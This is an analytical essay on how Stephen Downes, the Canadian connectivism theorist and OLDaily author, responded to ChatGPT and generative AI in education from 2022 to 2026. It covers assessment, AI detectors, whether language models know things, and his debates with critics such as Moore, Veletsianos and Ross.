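# Stephen Downes on ChatGPT and generative AI in education, 2022 to 2026

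## Stephen Downes and his view of learning before ChatGPT

Stephen Downes (born 1959) is a Canadian philosopher, programmer and commentator on online learning. Educators know him mainly for OLDaily, a newsletter he has written since 2001, and for a free internet course he ran in 2008 with George Siemens, another theorist of online learning. Many people consider it the first massive open online course, or MOOC. In November 2022 OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and teachers soon had to ask whether their students had written their own essays. Since then Downes has commented almost daily on ChatGPT and other generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or code. He favours its use by students and teachers, within limits. He also thinks that much of what alarms educators about it exposes faults in education that are older than AI. This opinion rests on a theory of learning he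 developed long before ChatGPT.

Downes's degrees are in philosophy, and he specialised in the theory of knowledge, the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of science, according to Media and Learning's short biography, *Stephen Downes*. Downes (2026) recalls in *25 Years of OLDaily* that by 1994 he had tutored at a distance for Athabasca University for seven years, had given up on his PhD, and was living in a cabin in northern Alberta with student loans to pay. He took a job at Assiniboine Community College in Manitoba, where he had to move the college from course packages and telephones to the web. The software he wrote there grew into gRSShopper, a tool for managing a website, which later ran the 2008 course.

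Downes joined the National Research Council of Canada, the federal research agency, in 2001 and stayed for just under 25 years. In *Stephen's Retirement FAQ*, Downes (2026) gave 8 April 2026 as his last day and described retiring as "trading money for freedom". He also promised that OLDaily would stay free to read, though he hoped that a hundred readers would each pay ten dollars a month to support it. By late November 2026 he had 30% of the support he had asked for and was still publishing.

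### How to read OLDaily

A typical post in Downes's newsletter, OLDaily, gives the title of someone else's article and a link to it, with his comment underneath. He writes of the early issues, "I praised, I criticized, I went off-topic, I philosophized." By May 2026 his database held 40,876 posts, most of them comments of this kind, across 6,584 issues.

A typical post is 100 or 200 words long. It gives the article's title, author and source, followed by Downes's comment, which often includes long quotations. This format makes him easy to misquote. On 24 November 2026, for instance, Downes (2026) ran a post titled "Why Education Cannot Be Automated", which is the title of an article by Ronnie Videla, Wendy Ross and May Britt Aros. They argue that AI appeals as a teacher chiefly to people who already think of teaching as the transmission of knowledge. Downes grants that they are "not wrong,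 in the main", but he calls their central question, what kind of pedagogy could resist automation, irrelevant. He says the real question is what kind of pedagogy supports the education we want. A reader who went by the headline would credit him with a thesis he accepts only in part and miss his main point.

Sometimes Downes only summarises, and a summary without comment is weak evidence that he agrees. First-person phrases such as "I think", "to my mind" and "my own thinking is" are the safest guide to his own views.

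For anything longer he uses his blog, Half an Hour, where he posted an essay on his theory of learning in February 2022. Tony Bates, a Canadian specialist in distance education, put its length at about 17,000 words in *Stephen Downes' latest contribution to the theory of connectivism* (2022) and said he wanted to challenge or consider almost every sentence. Where an essay and a passing comment in OLDaily seem to conflict, the essay deserves more weight, if only because Downes had room there to give his reasons.

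### "100% human-authored"

OLDaily's masthead carries the words "100% human-authored". Stefanie Panke began *If we want better AI, we have to become better people*, a 2025 interview for AACE Review, by asking Downes about them. He said he had added the notice a few years earlier, when AI summaries of curated articles were becoming a trend, because he wanted newcomers to know that he was doing something else. He adds his own context and background to the links he shares. The notice was not a protest against AI, which he told Panke he thinks is great and uses for lots of things.

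Downes (2024) had earlier given a more playful reason. Commenting on Pernille Tranberg's *Human-made Content Could Be The New Hype*, he wrote that, unlike an AI, he is as likely as not to draw an obscure connection, mix a metaphor or wander off after a squirrel. He was blunter in April 2026, after Miguel Guhlin demonstrated a tool that builds newsletters with AI. Downes responded that he would rather shut OLDaily down than let it become one of those newsletters, "because what matters in OLDaily is the voice". Yet he thought the tool might well do for a third-grade teacher's weekly update to parents. So his objection depends on what readers want from a piece of writing. He made the same distinction for Panke using the example of a letter from a relative, which we value because of who wrote it, however well or badly it is written.

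Outside the newsletter he uses AI freely. Downes (2023), in *How I Use AI*, listed the cruise control in his car, the software that removes speckles from his photographs, machine translation that let him read Tang poetry, and automatic transcripts of his talks. To Panke he mentioned search too, and said he lets AI help him write software because "it's better than I am". In November 2026 he was working with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, one on each screen, to build a personal learning program called CList, which Downes said he could never turn into a viable service without them. He even had ChatGPT write the biography on his own website, on the grounds that he hates writing about himself. (It is no great authority on the facts of his life, for the same reason.)

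Downes changed his mind about using AI to filter his reading. In the 2023 essay he described following almost a thousand feeds, which are streams of new items from websites. Leo, an AI service inside the feed reader Feedly, sorted the items and picked out the best ones for him. He liked Leo because he had trained it himself, so it did not depend on other people's priorities. Nine months later he loaded the same list of feeds into a plain reader with no AI. In *AI Drift*, Downes (2024) says he was struck by how much he had been missing. Some feeds had died without his noticing, and he had missed new material that fitted none of his categories. He used the term "AI drift" for the way people slide into new habits when AI surrounds them, and he declined to call it good or bad.

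Commenting elsewhere on a long blog post about AI search, Downes distinguished research that aims to solve problems from research that aims at discovery. He argued that discovery depends on following links, a step that is lost when a tool hands over answers. This distinction helps to explain his unease. By 1 November 2026 he had made his own choice. Marc Watkins, who writes about AI in teaching, had described using an AI agent to curate his news. Downes (2026), commenting on Watkins's *Keeping Up with AI When the Classroom Is the Frontier*, answered that he depends on "my own hard-earned pattern recognition skills to find and filter sources". He added that each person must make this choice for themselves. Since Downes had tried the alternative, his remark is better read as a personal verdict than as a general warning against it.

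### Language models and connectivism

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. During training, the network predicts the next word or piece of a word in a stretch of text, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the right prediction slightly more likely. After an enormous number of adjustments, the network can continue almost any text by repeatedly picking a likely next piece and adding it. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions.

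The network does not look things up in a stored library of documents, although many chatbots can now also search the web. Downes quotes with approval Mark Johnson's remark that the technology "is not a database" and is more like a sieve whose structure comes from training.

Downes was familiar with this design, having studied neural networks in the 1990s. His theory of learning, connectivism, draws on the same idea. Siemens introduced the name in a 2004 paper, and Downes (2022) set out his own version in a long essay, *Connectivism*, nine months before ChatGPT appeared.

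The theory starts by defining two things as connected when a change of state in one can cause a change of state in the other. Downes means this literally, as a description of physical events. He illustrates it with a row of metronomes, started at random moments, on a plank that rests on two drink cans. Each swinging metronome pushes the plank a little, the plank pushes the others, and after a while they all tick together. The connections alone produce this order, without a leader or instructions.

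On this account, learning occurs when a network gains or loses units, or when it gains, loses, strengthens or weakens connections between them. Knowledge is the resulting pattern of connections. Downes argues that the brain therefore "is not a book or a library", and that it contains only a network and the signals that pass through it, not sentences or facts. He compares learning to building a muscle, which grows through use and not by being told to get bigger.

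The same holds for networks of people, since a society can learn too. Siemens treats the brain and the world of friends, websites and databases as one large network, so part of what a person knows is outside that person. Downes instead distinguishes two networks, one neural and one social, which affect each other through perception and communication.

For example, a beginner can memorise the instruction to knead dough until it is smooth and elastic, repeat it in a test and still not know when to stop. She learns by copying someone who bakes well and spoiling a few loaves of her own, until she can feel when the dough is ready. In connectivist terms, her knowledge of dough consists of the connections that repeated experience has formed between what she feels, what she sees and what she does next, rather than information transferred from the baker.

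Downes has a similar principle for teachers: "to teach is to model and demonstrate; to learn is to practice and reflect". He told Panke that students "learn by imitating, not by being told".

He contrasts this with how he thinks schooling mostly works, where teachers hand over a body of content, students remember it, and then they prove in some way that they have. His own grade 12 English class, in the 1970s, read Dickens, and the school checked that students had done the reading with little tests on details such as the colour of David Copperfield's coat. He thought the tests were pointless, boycotted them and failed the course. He told Panke that AI now shows "pretty definitively" that this sort of education is pointless, but by his own account he had reached that conclusion as a teenager.

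In *A review of Stephen Downes' theory of connectivism*, Bates (2022) doubts the theory's value. He agrees that learning is at bottom a physical process but thinks this explains little, just as calling a television drama a changing set of pixels does not explain the drama. He finds no answer to what exactly teachers should model and demonstrate, or in what order. He adds that people also learn outside networks, from a book or from a mother who teaches them to read, and that the theory lacks empirical support. By Bates's account, Downes replied that cognitivism (roughly, the view that the mind processes information as a computer does) has no value for understanding learning.

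The example of the book is the weakest of these objections, since reading changes connections in the reader's brain and Downes's definition covers it. The demand for guidance is harder to meet. A pupil who memorises the colour of a coat also changes connections in her brain, so by Downes's definition she has learned something, namely how to recall details for a test. Connectivism can explain why she may be no better at anything else, but it cannot by itself show that recall is the wrong thing to be good at. That requires a further judgement about what education is for, which Downes clearly has but cannot draw from the metronome example.

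### A prediction from May 2022

Downes applied this outlook to AI-written essays in a post on 19 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. The post contains three separate voices.

The oldest is from Mike Sharples, who discussed an essay by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, in *New AI tools that can write student essays require educators to rethink* (2022). Alastair Creelman described the experiment on his blog in *AI-generated essays* (2022). The user typed an opening sentence about learning styles, and GPT-3 wrote the rest, including references, some of them false. Creelman thought the essay was not very insightful but good enough to pass, and a plagiarism checker would not catch it because the text was original. A teacher could paste the essay back into GPT-3 and get a plausible comment on it. Sharples concluded that students would use AI to write assignments, teachers would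 use AI to assess them, and "nobody learns, nobody gains".

Sharples and Creelman both wanted to repair assessment. Sharples suggested that students find the faults in AI-written texts and improve them, and recommended more feedback and peer assessment. Creelman favoured interviews, presentations and debates, in which cheating is almost impossible.

Downes (2022) quotes Sharples's lines and asks whether live assessment is the answer. He expects that "we'll simply stop 'assessing'" and that employers will instead look at "the body of a person's actual professional work - however produced" when hiring. He expects that by then it will not matter whether the person used AI, so long as the job gets done.

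Downes does not mention connectivism in the post, but the prediction fits it well. If knowledge is a capacity that grows with practice and shows in what a person does, then an essay set only to prove that a student remembers something was always a poor substitute for looking at the student's work. The idea was not new to him in May 2022, since he introduces Sharples's warning by remarking that his readers have "heard it here before". His later view of AI and assessment therefore cannot have been a reaction to ChatGPT.

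The prediction concerns recruitment, which leaves a large gap. A seventeen-year-old has no professional work to examine, and Downes does not say how a teacher would know whether a student was learning anything in the years before such work exists. He later addressed the problem in the classroom under the name AI-agnostic assessment, which means setting a genuine task and judging how well it is done, whether or not the student used AI.

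## December 2022 to the end of 2023: first responses to ChatGPT

Within ten days of ChatGPT's release, the essayist Stephen Marche asked in *The Atlantic* whether it would kill the student essay, and wrote that nobody was prepared for what AI would do to universities. Downes (2022) replied on 9 December that he "wouldn't exactly say nobody", since people had long been writing about this. He had himself predicted in May that assessment would simply stop, but he agreed with Marche that "the system as a whole has no idea what's coming".

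On 14 December, Downes (2022) discussed the reporter Rebecca Heilweil's view that AI had become a problem because it was finally good at things, including writing essays. He highlighted her reminder that students had ghost-writers before GPT. With GPT, everyone could have one, "not merely the wealthy and well-connected".

If richer students could always buy essays, then an essay written at home never proved who wrote it, and teachers who regret losing that proof never had it. But it also matters how many students submit work they didn't write. A teacher who unknowingly marks one bought essay in a class of thirty still learns something about the other twenty-nine students. She learns almost nothing if a chatbot wrote all thirty. Equal access to a ghost-writer also doesn't give students the practice through which, on Downes's own theory, people learn.

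In the same issue, Downes commented on reports of empty classrooms, which some experts called a crisis of student disengagement. He remembered taking books and newspapers into class before the internet, and concluded, "The problem isn't the tech. It's the class." He reasoned similarly about ChatGPT over the following months.

### The collected posts of early 2023

Articles about ChatGPT arrived so fast that Downes began gathering a dozen or so in a single post. Most of the sentences in these posts paraphrase other people. On 9 January 2023 he included Doug Peterson, who thought ChatGPT might be the best thing for education since the ballpoint pen, and Autumn Caines, who found outright rejection appealing because the technology seemed tied to "dark ideologies". Brenna Gray wanted ground rules, and Marc Prensky told readers to prepare for many of their old ideas about learning to die. Downes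 himself added little more than a remark that he had read *Danny Dunn and the Homework Machine* as a child.

Downes states his opinions more clearly in his comments on single articles. Tony Bates had suggested that teachers try an assignment question on ChatGPT and then see whether they could improve the question. On 2 January Downes (2023) said this made good sense "if you're still designing assignments this way", but that people would stop designing them this way as ChatGPT improved. This extends his May prediction from recruitment to coursework, though he did not say what teachers would set instead.

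Downes placed himself between the enthusiasts and the objectors. On 10 January he wrote that nobody stood at either extreme, though critics sometimes wrote as if their opponents did. Yet Prensky and Caines, whom he had quoted the day before, arguably did hold extreme views. On 11 January he praised a list of ten facts about ChatGPT from Contact North, an Ontario distance-learning organisation, because it avoided hyperbolic claims that ChatGPT would replace everything or that nobody should use it for anything.

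Alan Levine, an educational technologist, complained that users had no mental model of how ChatGPT worked and were drawing conclusions from whatever it produced. Downes thought he had one. He compared a chatbot's answer to a word-association test, in which a stimulus activates part of your neural network and you respond with the word most similar to that part. With a small adjustment, the same process produces what comes next instead of what is most similar. He suggested teaching children the idea through the *Sesame Street* game of spotting which thing does not belong, and only then moving on to data and algorithms. The comparison is loose, since people are not trained the way language models are, but it explains why he was less startled than most by a machine's fluent sentences.

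Downes did not think ChatGPT's writing was reliable. The technology site CNET had published 78 articles written by AI and had to correct several of them. On 19 January 2023 Downes wrote that "People shouldn't be using chatGPT for anything serious", also because low-paid workers had been used to make its output palatable. He asked whether teachers who were drafting AI policies for their classrooms had considered these wider social issues. Yet on 31 January he could not "really disagree" with Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that AI was here and people might as well learn to use it. Mollick had used AI to generate fifty ideas for a dental hygiene business, and Downes thought they were not bad. The two comments are compatible if "serious" means work in which an unnoticed error does harm, since a bad business idea does no harm until somebody acts on it.

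Alexandra Mihai, who writes about university teaching, argued that academia's reaction to ChatGPT had more to do with academic culture than with the tool. She listed poor working conditions, distrust of students and the lack of a plan for teaching. On 24 January, Downes wrote "Quite right" and added that much of what he read treated students and educators as pawns. He had made a similar point the day before, after Tony Hirst said he would rather spend his time among people left out of digital life. Downes (2023) responded that society had excluded the same people before digital technology, when most of us did not see or care about them. I think both responses are right about where the problems come from, but neither addresses whether AI makes them worse.

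Downes was least charitable about the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. On 29 March Downes described the institute as some MIT professors, some actors and Elon Musk, and suspected that they were more worried about being left behind by Microsoft and Google than about ethics. He added that plenty of people were already working on the ethics of AI. He may have been right about some signatories' motives, but that doesn't show whether a pause was a good idea.

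Downes's hopes for AI in education are clearest in a comment from around early March 2023. Donald Clark, a writer on learning technology, had argued that most people want a working knowledge of things they are trying to do, and that AI could supply help on demand in place of abstract courses. In *PedAIgogy*, Downes said this "pretty accurately" described what generative AI meant for learning, and invited readers to compare it with connectivism. Later that year he said he loved a prompt in a teaching guide that turned ChatGPT into a tutor who explains ideas and asks the student questions. But when a Walton Family Foundation survey found that teachers were using ChatGPT more than students were, Downes said he did not trust research of this kind, because foundations often have an agenda.

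### School bans and AI detectors

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT soon after its release, citing fears of cheating. On 5 January Downes wondered what message a school sends when it responds to a challenge by banning technology. He recalled people rolling their eyes at calculator bans when he was young, and asked whether the schools had expected time to roll back. He wrote that if they wanted to ban something dangerous, they should ban guns. Klein reported in *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (2023) that the district had reversed its position by May.

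The calculator comparison supports less than he wanted it to. Schools let calculators in, but many still make children do arithmetic by hand first, which amounts to a temporary ban. He was also too quick to dismiss the return to pen-and-paper exams at some Australian universities. He wrote that this "won't stop the cheaters, of course", but gave no reason. A supervised handwritten exam does stop students from pasting in answers from ChatGPT, even if there are other things it fails to stop or measure.

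His case against detectors is better. On 27 December Downes (2022) warned teachers who expected to recognise AI writing that, in a study by Elizabeth Clark and colleagues, untrained readers did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's text from human text, and training helped them little. When Turnitin, which sells plagiarism checking to schools and universities, announced an AI detector for April 2023, Downes remarked that it "pretty much had to do this", because newcomers saw a market in detection and Turnitin could lose its existing business to them. That spring he also noted that no detector would catch the writing aids that companies were building into ordinary programs such as Google Docs.

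After Turnitin launched its detector, Downes made his most important objection to such software, which was that in practice the algorithm's result is treated as a judgement that the student has to disprove, "the exact opposite of what we would consider fair and just". One accused student had defended himself with the saved history of his document, which showed him writing it, and with research on detectors' mistakes. The founder of GPTZero, a detection company, said he did not want anyone to make final academic decisions with his tool, and Downes asked what instructors were then supposed to do with the result. His objection holds even if detectors are rarely wrong, because any false accusation leaves an honest student having to prove a negative.

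On 25 April Downes shared a story that shows how little some teachers understood ChatGPT. A professor had advised colleagues to paste students' work into ChatGPT and ask whether ChatGPT had written it. Six frantic emails from students followed, and another student came to the office in tears.

Later in 2023, Downes was also questioning the purpose of detection. In *Publishers, Don't Use AI Detection Tools!*, he asked, if an article has academic merit, "who cares if it was written using the ..." That is a fair question for a journal, since its readers want the findings. But a teacher seldom needs the essay itself, and assigns it so that students will do the work of writing it.

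### Jennifer Moore on the work that teaches

Downes's exchange with Jennifer Moore, a software engineer, centres on that difference between the product and the practice of making it. In *Losing the imitation game*, published in April 2023, Moore argued against using language models to program. She said the hard part of the job is building a mental model of a complex system, including the software, the people who work on it and the trade-offs they have made, and keeping that model up to date. Writing code is the easy part, but programmers build the model by making small changes and watching how the system responds. A profession that hands the easy tasks to a machine therefore undermines its own future, she argued, because its members learn from those tasks. She applied the same argument to careers, since people need the early jobs to learn how to do the later ones.

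Downes (2023), in a post also titled *Losing the imitation game*, answered only the short version that Moore had posted on the social network Mastodon, where she wrote that giving a computer the work most conducive to learning was "selling out our futures". He thought this "depends a lot on what we need to learn". Programmers once wrote machine language, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. They then moved to assembler, which gives those instructions names, and later to languages that a compiler translates. Today they also rely on frameworks written by others. Each step took away work that had once taught people something, but programming survived. He also suggested that our idea of understanding was changing, and that "The age of formal systems - whether algorithmic or conceptual - is ending."

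The history shows that a task can be instructive and still be safe to give up. Hardly anyone now needs to learn machine language, and Moore does not say how to tell which easy tasks matter and which will also become unnecessary. But a compiler follows fixed rules, so a programmer who understands her own code can predict what the program will do without reading the compiled code. A request in ordinary English leaves much more unspecified, and the model fills the gaps with choices that, as Moore says, nobody made and nobody can explain. Someone still has to judge the result, and Downes does not say how that person will get practice.

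It is also odd that Downes disagrees with Moore here. Moore holds that people acquire the skill of building mental models only by doing it, which is very close to Downes's own principle that to learn is to practise and reflect. They disagree about whether there will be anything left to learn at this level, and on that question Downes makes a forecast about formal systems but gives no argument for it.

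Moore doubted that the models could manage more than trivial programming, and Downes's later use of them to build CList is evidence against this. Her point about learning does not depend on that doubt. If anything, it gets stronger as the models improve, because there is less reason to give beginners the work. But she offered no evidence that programmers who use AI fail to form a mental model of the system. Some may form one by questioning the AI and testing what it produces.

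### George Veletsianos on whose values should count

In January 2023, Downes had an exchange with George Veletsianos, a researcher in online education, about instructional designers, who plan courses and materials, often with a professor who knows the subject. David Wiley had proposed that language models write the designers' first drafts and the designers edit them. In *AI, ChatGPT, instructional design, and prompt crafting*, Veletsianos asked what designers would need to know to do this.

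Veletsianos gave ChatGPT three prompts, each asking for a way to assess whether students understood opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative one gives up. When he asked for a "good" question, ChatGPT produced a case about a business owner with $100,000 who is choosing between new equipment and a second location. For an "efficient" question, it wrote a multiple-choice item. For an "equitable" one, it wrote a scenario in which students have $1,000, want a computer for $800 and a phone for $200, and must explain their choice in their own words. He concluded that users have to guide a model towards particular values and should not assume that its first response reflects their own.

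Downes was doubtful, writing that at some point we might become uncomfortable with the idea that one designer's values can outweigh the insights of "the thousands or millions of voices that feed into an AI". He admitted that AI at the time was not a model of dedication to truth, justice or equity, but was sure that this was "a very temporary state of affairs".

Veletsianos called this a good point and set out two assumptions behind his own view. The first was that the designer had developed a commitment to truth, justice, equity and decolonization and could apply it at work. He was hopeful about this. The second was that AI would come to reflect such values only if society regulated and redesigned it. He was less hopeful about this, but added that he would like to be wrong.

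Downes is right that a designer has no special authority over what is just. Veletsianos avoids the difficulty by assuming a designer with good values, and does not say what should happen when two conscientious designers disagree. But Downes treats a model's answer as the considered view of everyone whose writing went into it. A value that appears often in that writing may only be a common prejudice. Companies also choose the text and then train the model further to give some answers rather than others, partly using the low-paid labour that Downes had complained about five days earlier. A designer who rewrites a prompt is therefore overruling a company's choices at least as much as the views of the people who wrote the text.

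The three prompts show only that wording changes the output. We don't know whether the third question is fairer to anyone, because the only evidence is that ChatGPT said so. The question is also bad economics, because an $800 computer and a $200 phone cost exactly $1,000 together, so the student can buy both and doesn't have to choose. An editor would need to know economics to catch that mistake, and a commitment to equity would not help.

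Downes was inconsistent about how much the designer contributes. On the same day, he rejected Wiley's claim that a model's output would reflect instructional expertise in proportion to the expertise in the prompt, arguing that nothing else in AI is proportional to the input. A week later, he found it reasonable that Philippa Hardman's long prompts for educators, which specify a role for the AI, a teaching strategy and a context, would produce better results. This concedes most of Wiley's claim, though not the strict proportion.

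The weakest part of Downes's reply to Veletsianos is the word "temporary", because he did not explain how AI would become more just. He had an explanation by his 2025 interview with Panke, where he tied better AI to better people.

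## 2024 and 2025: whether AI knows anything, and who should shape it

In 2024 Downes began asking what people mean by "know" when they say that ChatGPT doesn't really know anything. Teachers often give students this warning. If they are right, students have little reason to rely on ChatGPT, and Downes's hopes for AI in education look misplaced.

### What it takes to know something

On 10 April 2024 Downes recommended Tobias Zwingmann's explanation of language models as "pretty good", but objected to one small part, which said that ChatGPT doesn't really "know" anything and has no self-awareness or consciousness. Downes asked since when knowledge consists of either. He pointed to the widely discussed definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which he broke into three conditions: someone asserts that a proposition is true or false, the proposition is true, and there are grounds for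 the assertion. None of these mentions consciousness, and he wrote that anyone who includes it as a fourth condition needs to explain what it adds.

This argument works against Zwingmann, because a lack of consciousness doesn't by itself show a lack of knowledge. Knowing that a source is conscious also doesn't help a student decide whether to trust its answer, since her classmates are conscious and often wrong. But Downes only rebuts a bad reason for denying that ChatGPT knows things, and doesn't ask whether it meets his three conditions.

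Truth is the easier condition for ChatGPT to meet, since many of its answers are true. Belief is harder, and Downes understates the difficulty by treating belief as assertion. Actors on stage assert things they don't believe. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which restates five philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models, includes a stricter standard from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell. Sartwell thinks true belief is enough for knowledge, but that a lucky guess is not a belief, because a belief belongs to a system of related beliefs. By that standard, a model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia believes it only if it also denies that Sydney is the capital, however we word the question.

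As for whether models have grounds for their claims, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats belief as a degree of confidence and examines how evidence changes it. Given true and relevant evidence, the models were confident and accurate. They responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, and irrelevant evidence, which should have made no difference, made them less confident and less accurate. These models are now old, and irrelevant details also confuse people, so the result suggests that the models grasp evidence imperfectly rather than not at all. Also, most of what a person knows comes from books and teachers she can no longer name. If she can know the date of a battle because her sources were mostly reliable, a model's training text may give it grounds in much the same way.

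So by Downes's conditions, a model probably knows some things and not others. It is much more likely to know capital cities than the page numbers of an obscure article. A student would gain more from learning to tell these cases apart than from hearing that ChatGPT knows nothing.

Some critics have a better objection than Zwingmann's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions of it. Yildirim and Paul grant the models "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions, but not the grounded, conceptual understanding that people have. Goddu and colleagues deny that the models have genuine beliefs at all, and think it dangerous to credit them with even part of human knowledge, because we then misjudge their limitations. Neither version depends on consciousness. On this view, the models lack a grasp of what the words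 are about, and that grasp does make a practical difference. A person who has kneaded dough can notice a mistake in a recipe that someone who has only read recipes would miss.

It is a little odd for Downes to rely on justified true belief, since he holds that the brain contains no sentences or facts, but he can fairly use the definition to show that even the traditional account of knowledge doesn't require consciousness. His own theory makes it almost too easy to conclude that AI knows something. If knowledge is a pattern of connections formed by experience, any trained neural network has some, and the remaining question is what that knowledge is about. A language model has certainly learned patterns in what people write about dough, but connectivism leaves open whether that amounts to knowing about dough.

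The issue came up again in November 2024, after OpenAI published Jay Dixit's *A Student's Guide to Writing with ChatGPT*, which suggested twelve ways for students to write with the tool. Dixit himself warned in the guide that generating an essay deprives students of practice. In *A Student's Guide to Not Writing with ChatGPT* (2024), Arthur Perret, a university researcher and teacher, rejected all twelve suggestions. In six of his replies, he gave the reason that ChatGPT does not understand anything.

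Downes was unimpressed by the article but enjoyed Perret's comments underneath it, in which Perret conceded that this claim was debatable. Downes also picked out a challenge from Marcello Vitali-Rosati about creativity. Vitali-Rosati treats temperature, the setting that controls how readily a language model chooses less likely words, as a formal definition of creativity. He argues that anyone who thinks creativity is more than that must define the rest formally or admit to having unclear ideas. This resembles Downes's own demand about consciousness, but it is too strict, because people could recognise creative work long before anyone had formally defined it. Downes would fail the test himself, since he told Panke that thinking is a kind of organisation and that the formal description of it is "probably wrong in important ways".

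Perret fell back on the claim that ChatGPT understands how to communicate but doesn't understand information. He argued that even at 99.99% accuracy, some risk of error would remain, but that is also true of textbooks and librarians. He is more persuasive about practice. A student who gets her counterarguments from ChatGPT doesn't learn to think of them herself, even if ChatGPT understands everything. Downes's theory of learning leads to the same conclusion, yet he summed up this part of the article as "you'll stunt your growth" without further comment.

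### The May 2025 talk on connectivism and AI

Downes gave his fullest account of what people and neural networks have in common on 16 May 2025, in *Connectivism and Artificial Intelligence in education*, an online keynote for a congress at the National Autonomous University of Mexico. The audience worked in high school and pre-university education.

He told them that a concept is a pattern spread across many neurons, and that the same network can hold the patterns for a tree and a dog. In a brain, neurons that are active together tend to become connected, a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. In software, a training program adjusts the connections. Either way, in Downes's words, "To know is to recognize." Unlike a stranger, you can pick out your mother among a hundred people at a bus station without applying a rule or a description, because seeing her activates a pattern formed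 by years of experience.

He had earlier compared a chatbot's answer to a word-association test, and now he gave the audience one. "Bacon and" mostly gets "eggs". For "Wayne", the Mexican audience offered Bruce, as in Batman, while a Canadian would say Gretzky, after the hockey player. One participant, José, had no answer because the name meant nothing to him. Downes said that a large language model does the same thing, except that it considers a much longer phrase.

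"Exactly" is too strong, and he had said earlier in the talk that human and computer learning would not be exactly the same. He said the main difference was experience. He showed a picture of a woman made of dots and claimed that only humans see her, because only humans have experience of women. That is doubtful, since image-recognition networks trained on photographs can also find people in pictures. He made the point better to Panke when he said that AI will always have more expertise than we do if expertise means a store of facts, but that a person also has a particular history, and no AI can have had his. He told her that he went to Iceland to be in a place he couldn't imagine, and that what he had imagined turned out to be a shallow copy of the real thing. But no other person can have had his history either. That is a reason to value different people's experience, and it doesn't show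 that machines can't learn from experience of their own.

Downes concluded that AI is a set of tools that people can use to learn, "not a tool to teach people". He thought much of the criticism of robot tutors such as Khanmigo, the Khan Academy's AI tutor, was justified. They offer what he calls personalised learning, in which a school or a program decides what you need to know, adapts the route to you and tests you at the end. In personal learning, by contrast, you start from your own project or interest, and the teacher or the AI supports you. You still have to do the practice, reflection and trial and error, because AI "does none of these things for us".

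His own software illustrated what he meant by support. It uses AI to search, translate articles, summarise online conversations and draft a template for whatever he wants to write. Search and translation give him access to things he couldn't otherwise read. The template is harder to count as support. Downes said it helps him structure his thoughts and reflect critically on his reading, but deciding on a structure is part of reflecting, and he had just told the audience that we have to reflect for ourselves. An experienced writer loses little by starting from a template, but a fifteen-year-old who has never structured an argument may miss the practice she most needs.

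In the interview with Panke, Downes also argues against a rival view of learning. He says Paul Kirschner, a Dutch educational psychologist, thinks humans are like computer processors "with buffers and limits", and that John Sweller's cognitive load theory rests on the same idea. Downes thinks they have the comparison backwards, because engineers designed neural networks to imitate brains. Those networks now power generative AI, while rule-based AI systems "collapsed and failed".

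The rival view is stronger than this suggests. Most people can't multiply 47 by 86 in their heads, although they know every step, because they lose track of the intermediate results. Sweller's theory starts from such limits in working memory, which holds what we are thinking about and can handle only a few new items at once. An experienced algebra student sees a familiar type of equation as a single item, while a beginner sees a dozen separate symbols. If the beginner has to find the solution alone, the search leaves her little attention for noticing how such equations work. In many experiments, beginners learned more by studying worked examples than by solving the same problems unaided, and this advantage shrank or reversed as they became more skilled.

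None of this requires the brain to be a computer. A neural network can also have a bottleneck, so the success of neural networks isn't evidence against limited working memory. The two sides are also closer on teaching than Downes suggests, because he says that to teach is to model and demonstrate, and a worked example is a demonstration. They differ over who should choose the task. Personal learning begins with a project the learner defines, which suits people who already know enough to define a good one, while Sweller's findings are about people who don't yet know enough to do that.

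### Heather Ross and the soul of open education

Downes has spent much of his career on open educational resources, teaching materials that anyone may use, adapt and share for free. In August 2024 Heather Ross of the University of Saskatchewan argued in *The Soul of Open is In Danger* that generative AI goes against everything the open education movement stands for. Her university's students would save about $1.95 million that year through open materials, up from about $30,000 ten years earlier. She also cared about benefits other than savings, such as the nutrition brochures students had made for community organisations. She wrote the post in response to an announcement by David Wiley, a prominent advocate of open resources, that the movement should shift its focus to generative AI because it was a more powerful way to widen access to education.

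Ross told those who wanted generative AI in open education to "get off our field", and she had five main objections. She argued that generative AI serves the privileged and harms many of the people open education is meant to help. It uses a great deal of energy, and a great deal of fresh water for cooling. It misrepresents marginalised groups: when the educator Maha Bali asked several AI tools for examples of terrorist attacks, almost every example had Muslim perpetrators. Its makers trained it on copyrighted work without permission, whereas open education credits its contributors. Finally, Ross considered taking other people's work this way to be theft at the least and colonisation at worst.

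Downes first answered in a short post, noting that he had made Wiley's argument several years earlier. He then replied point by point in *What Is the Soul of Open Educational Resources?*. On access, he argued that AI removes the bottleneck of production costs, and that a reasonably educated person can now create a logic textbook in a day. He said that rich people use AI, but they also use roads, and that is no reason not to build them. He accepted that it would be a good argument if AI harms the people open education serves, but said someone has to demonstrate the harm.

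Downes answered the environmental objection by comparing a projection that AI would use 80 to 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2027 with the 24,398 the world used in 2022, and called AI's share a rounding error. This is his weakest reply, because the projection is now old, almost any single activity looks small next to the world's consumption, and he said nothing about water. He also called the environmental argument a straw man, saying that nobody is seriously denying climate change, but Ross hadn't accused anyone of denying it.

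He conceded the point about misrepresentation and blamed the training data, which reproduces the prejudices of commercial media, governments and everyone else. He proposed that marginalised communities contribute more of that data, with AI helping them transcribe, translate and produce their own materials. This goes further than his exchange with Veletsianos, where he had only called such faults temporary. But it leaves much of the work to the people the tools misrepresent, and a few thousand new texts by Muslim authors may not outweigh decades of news coverage.

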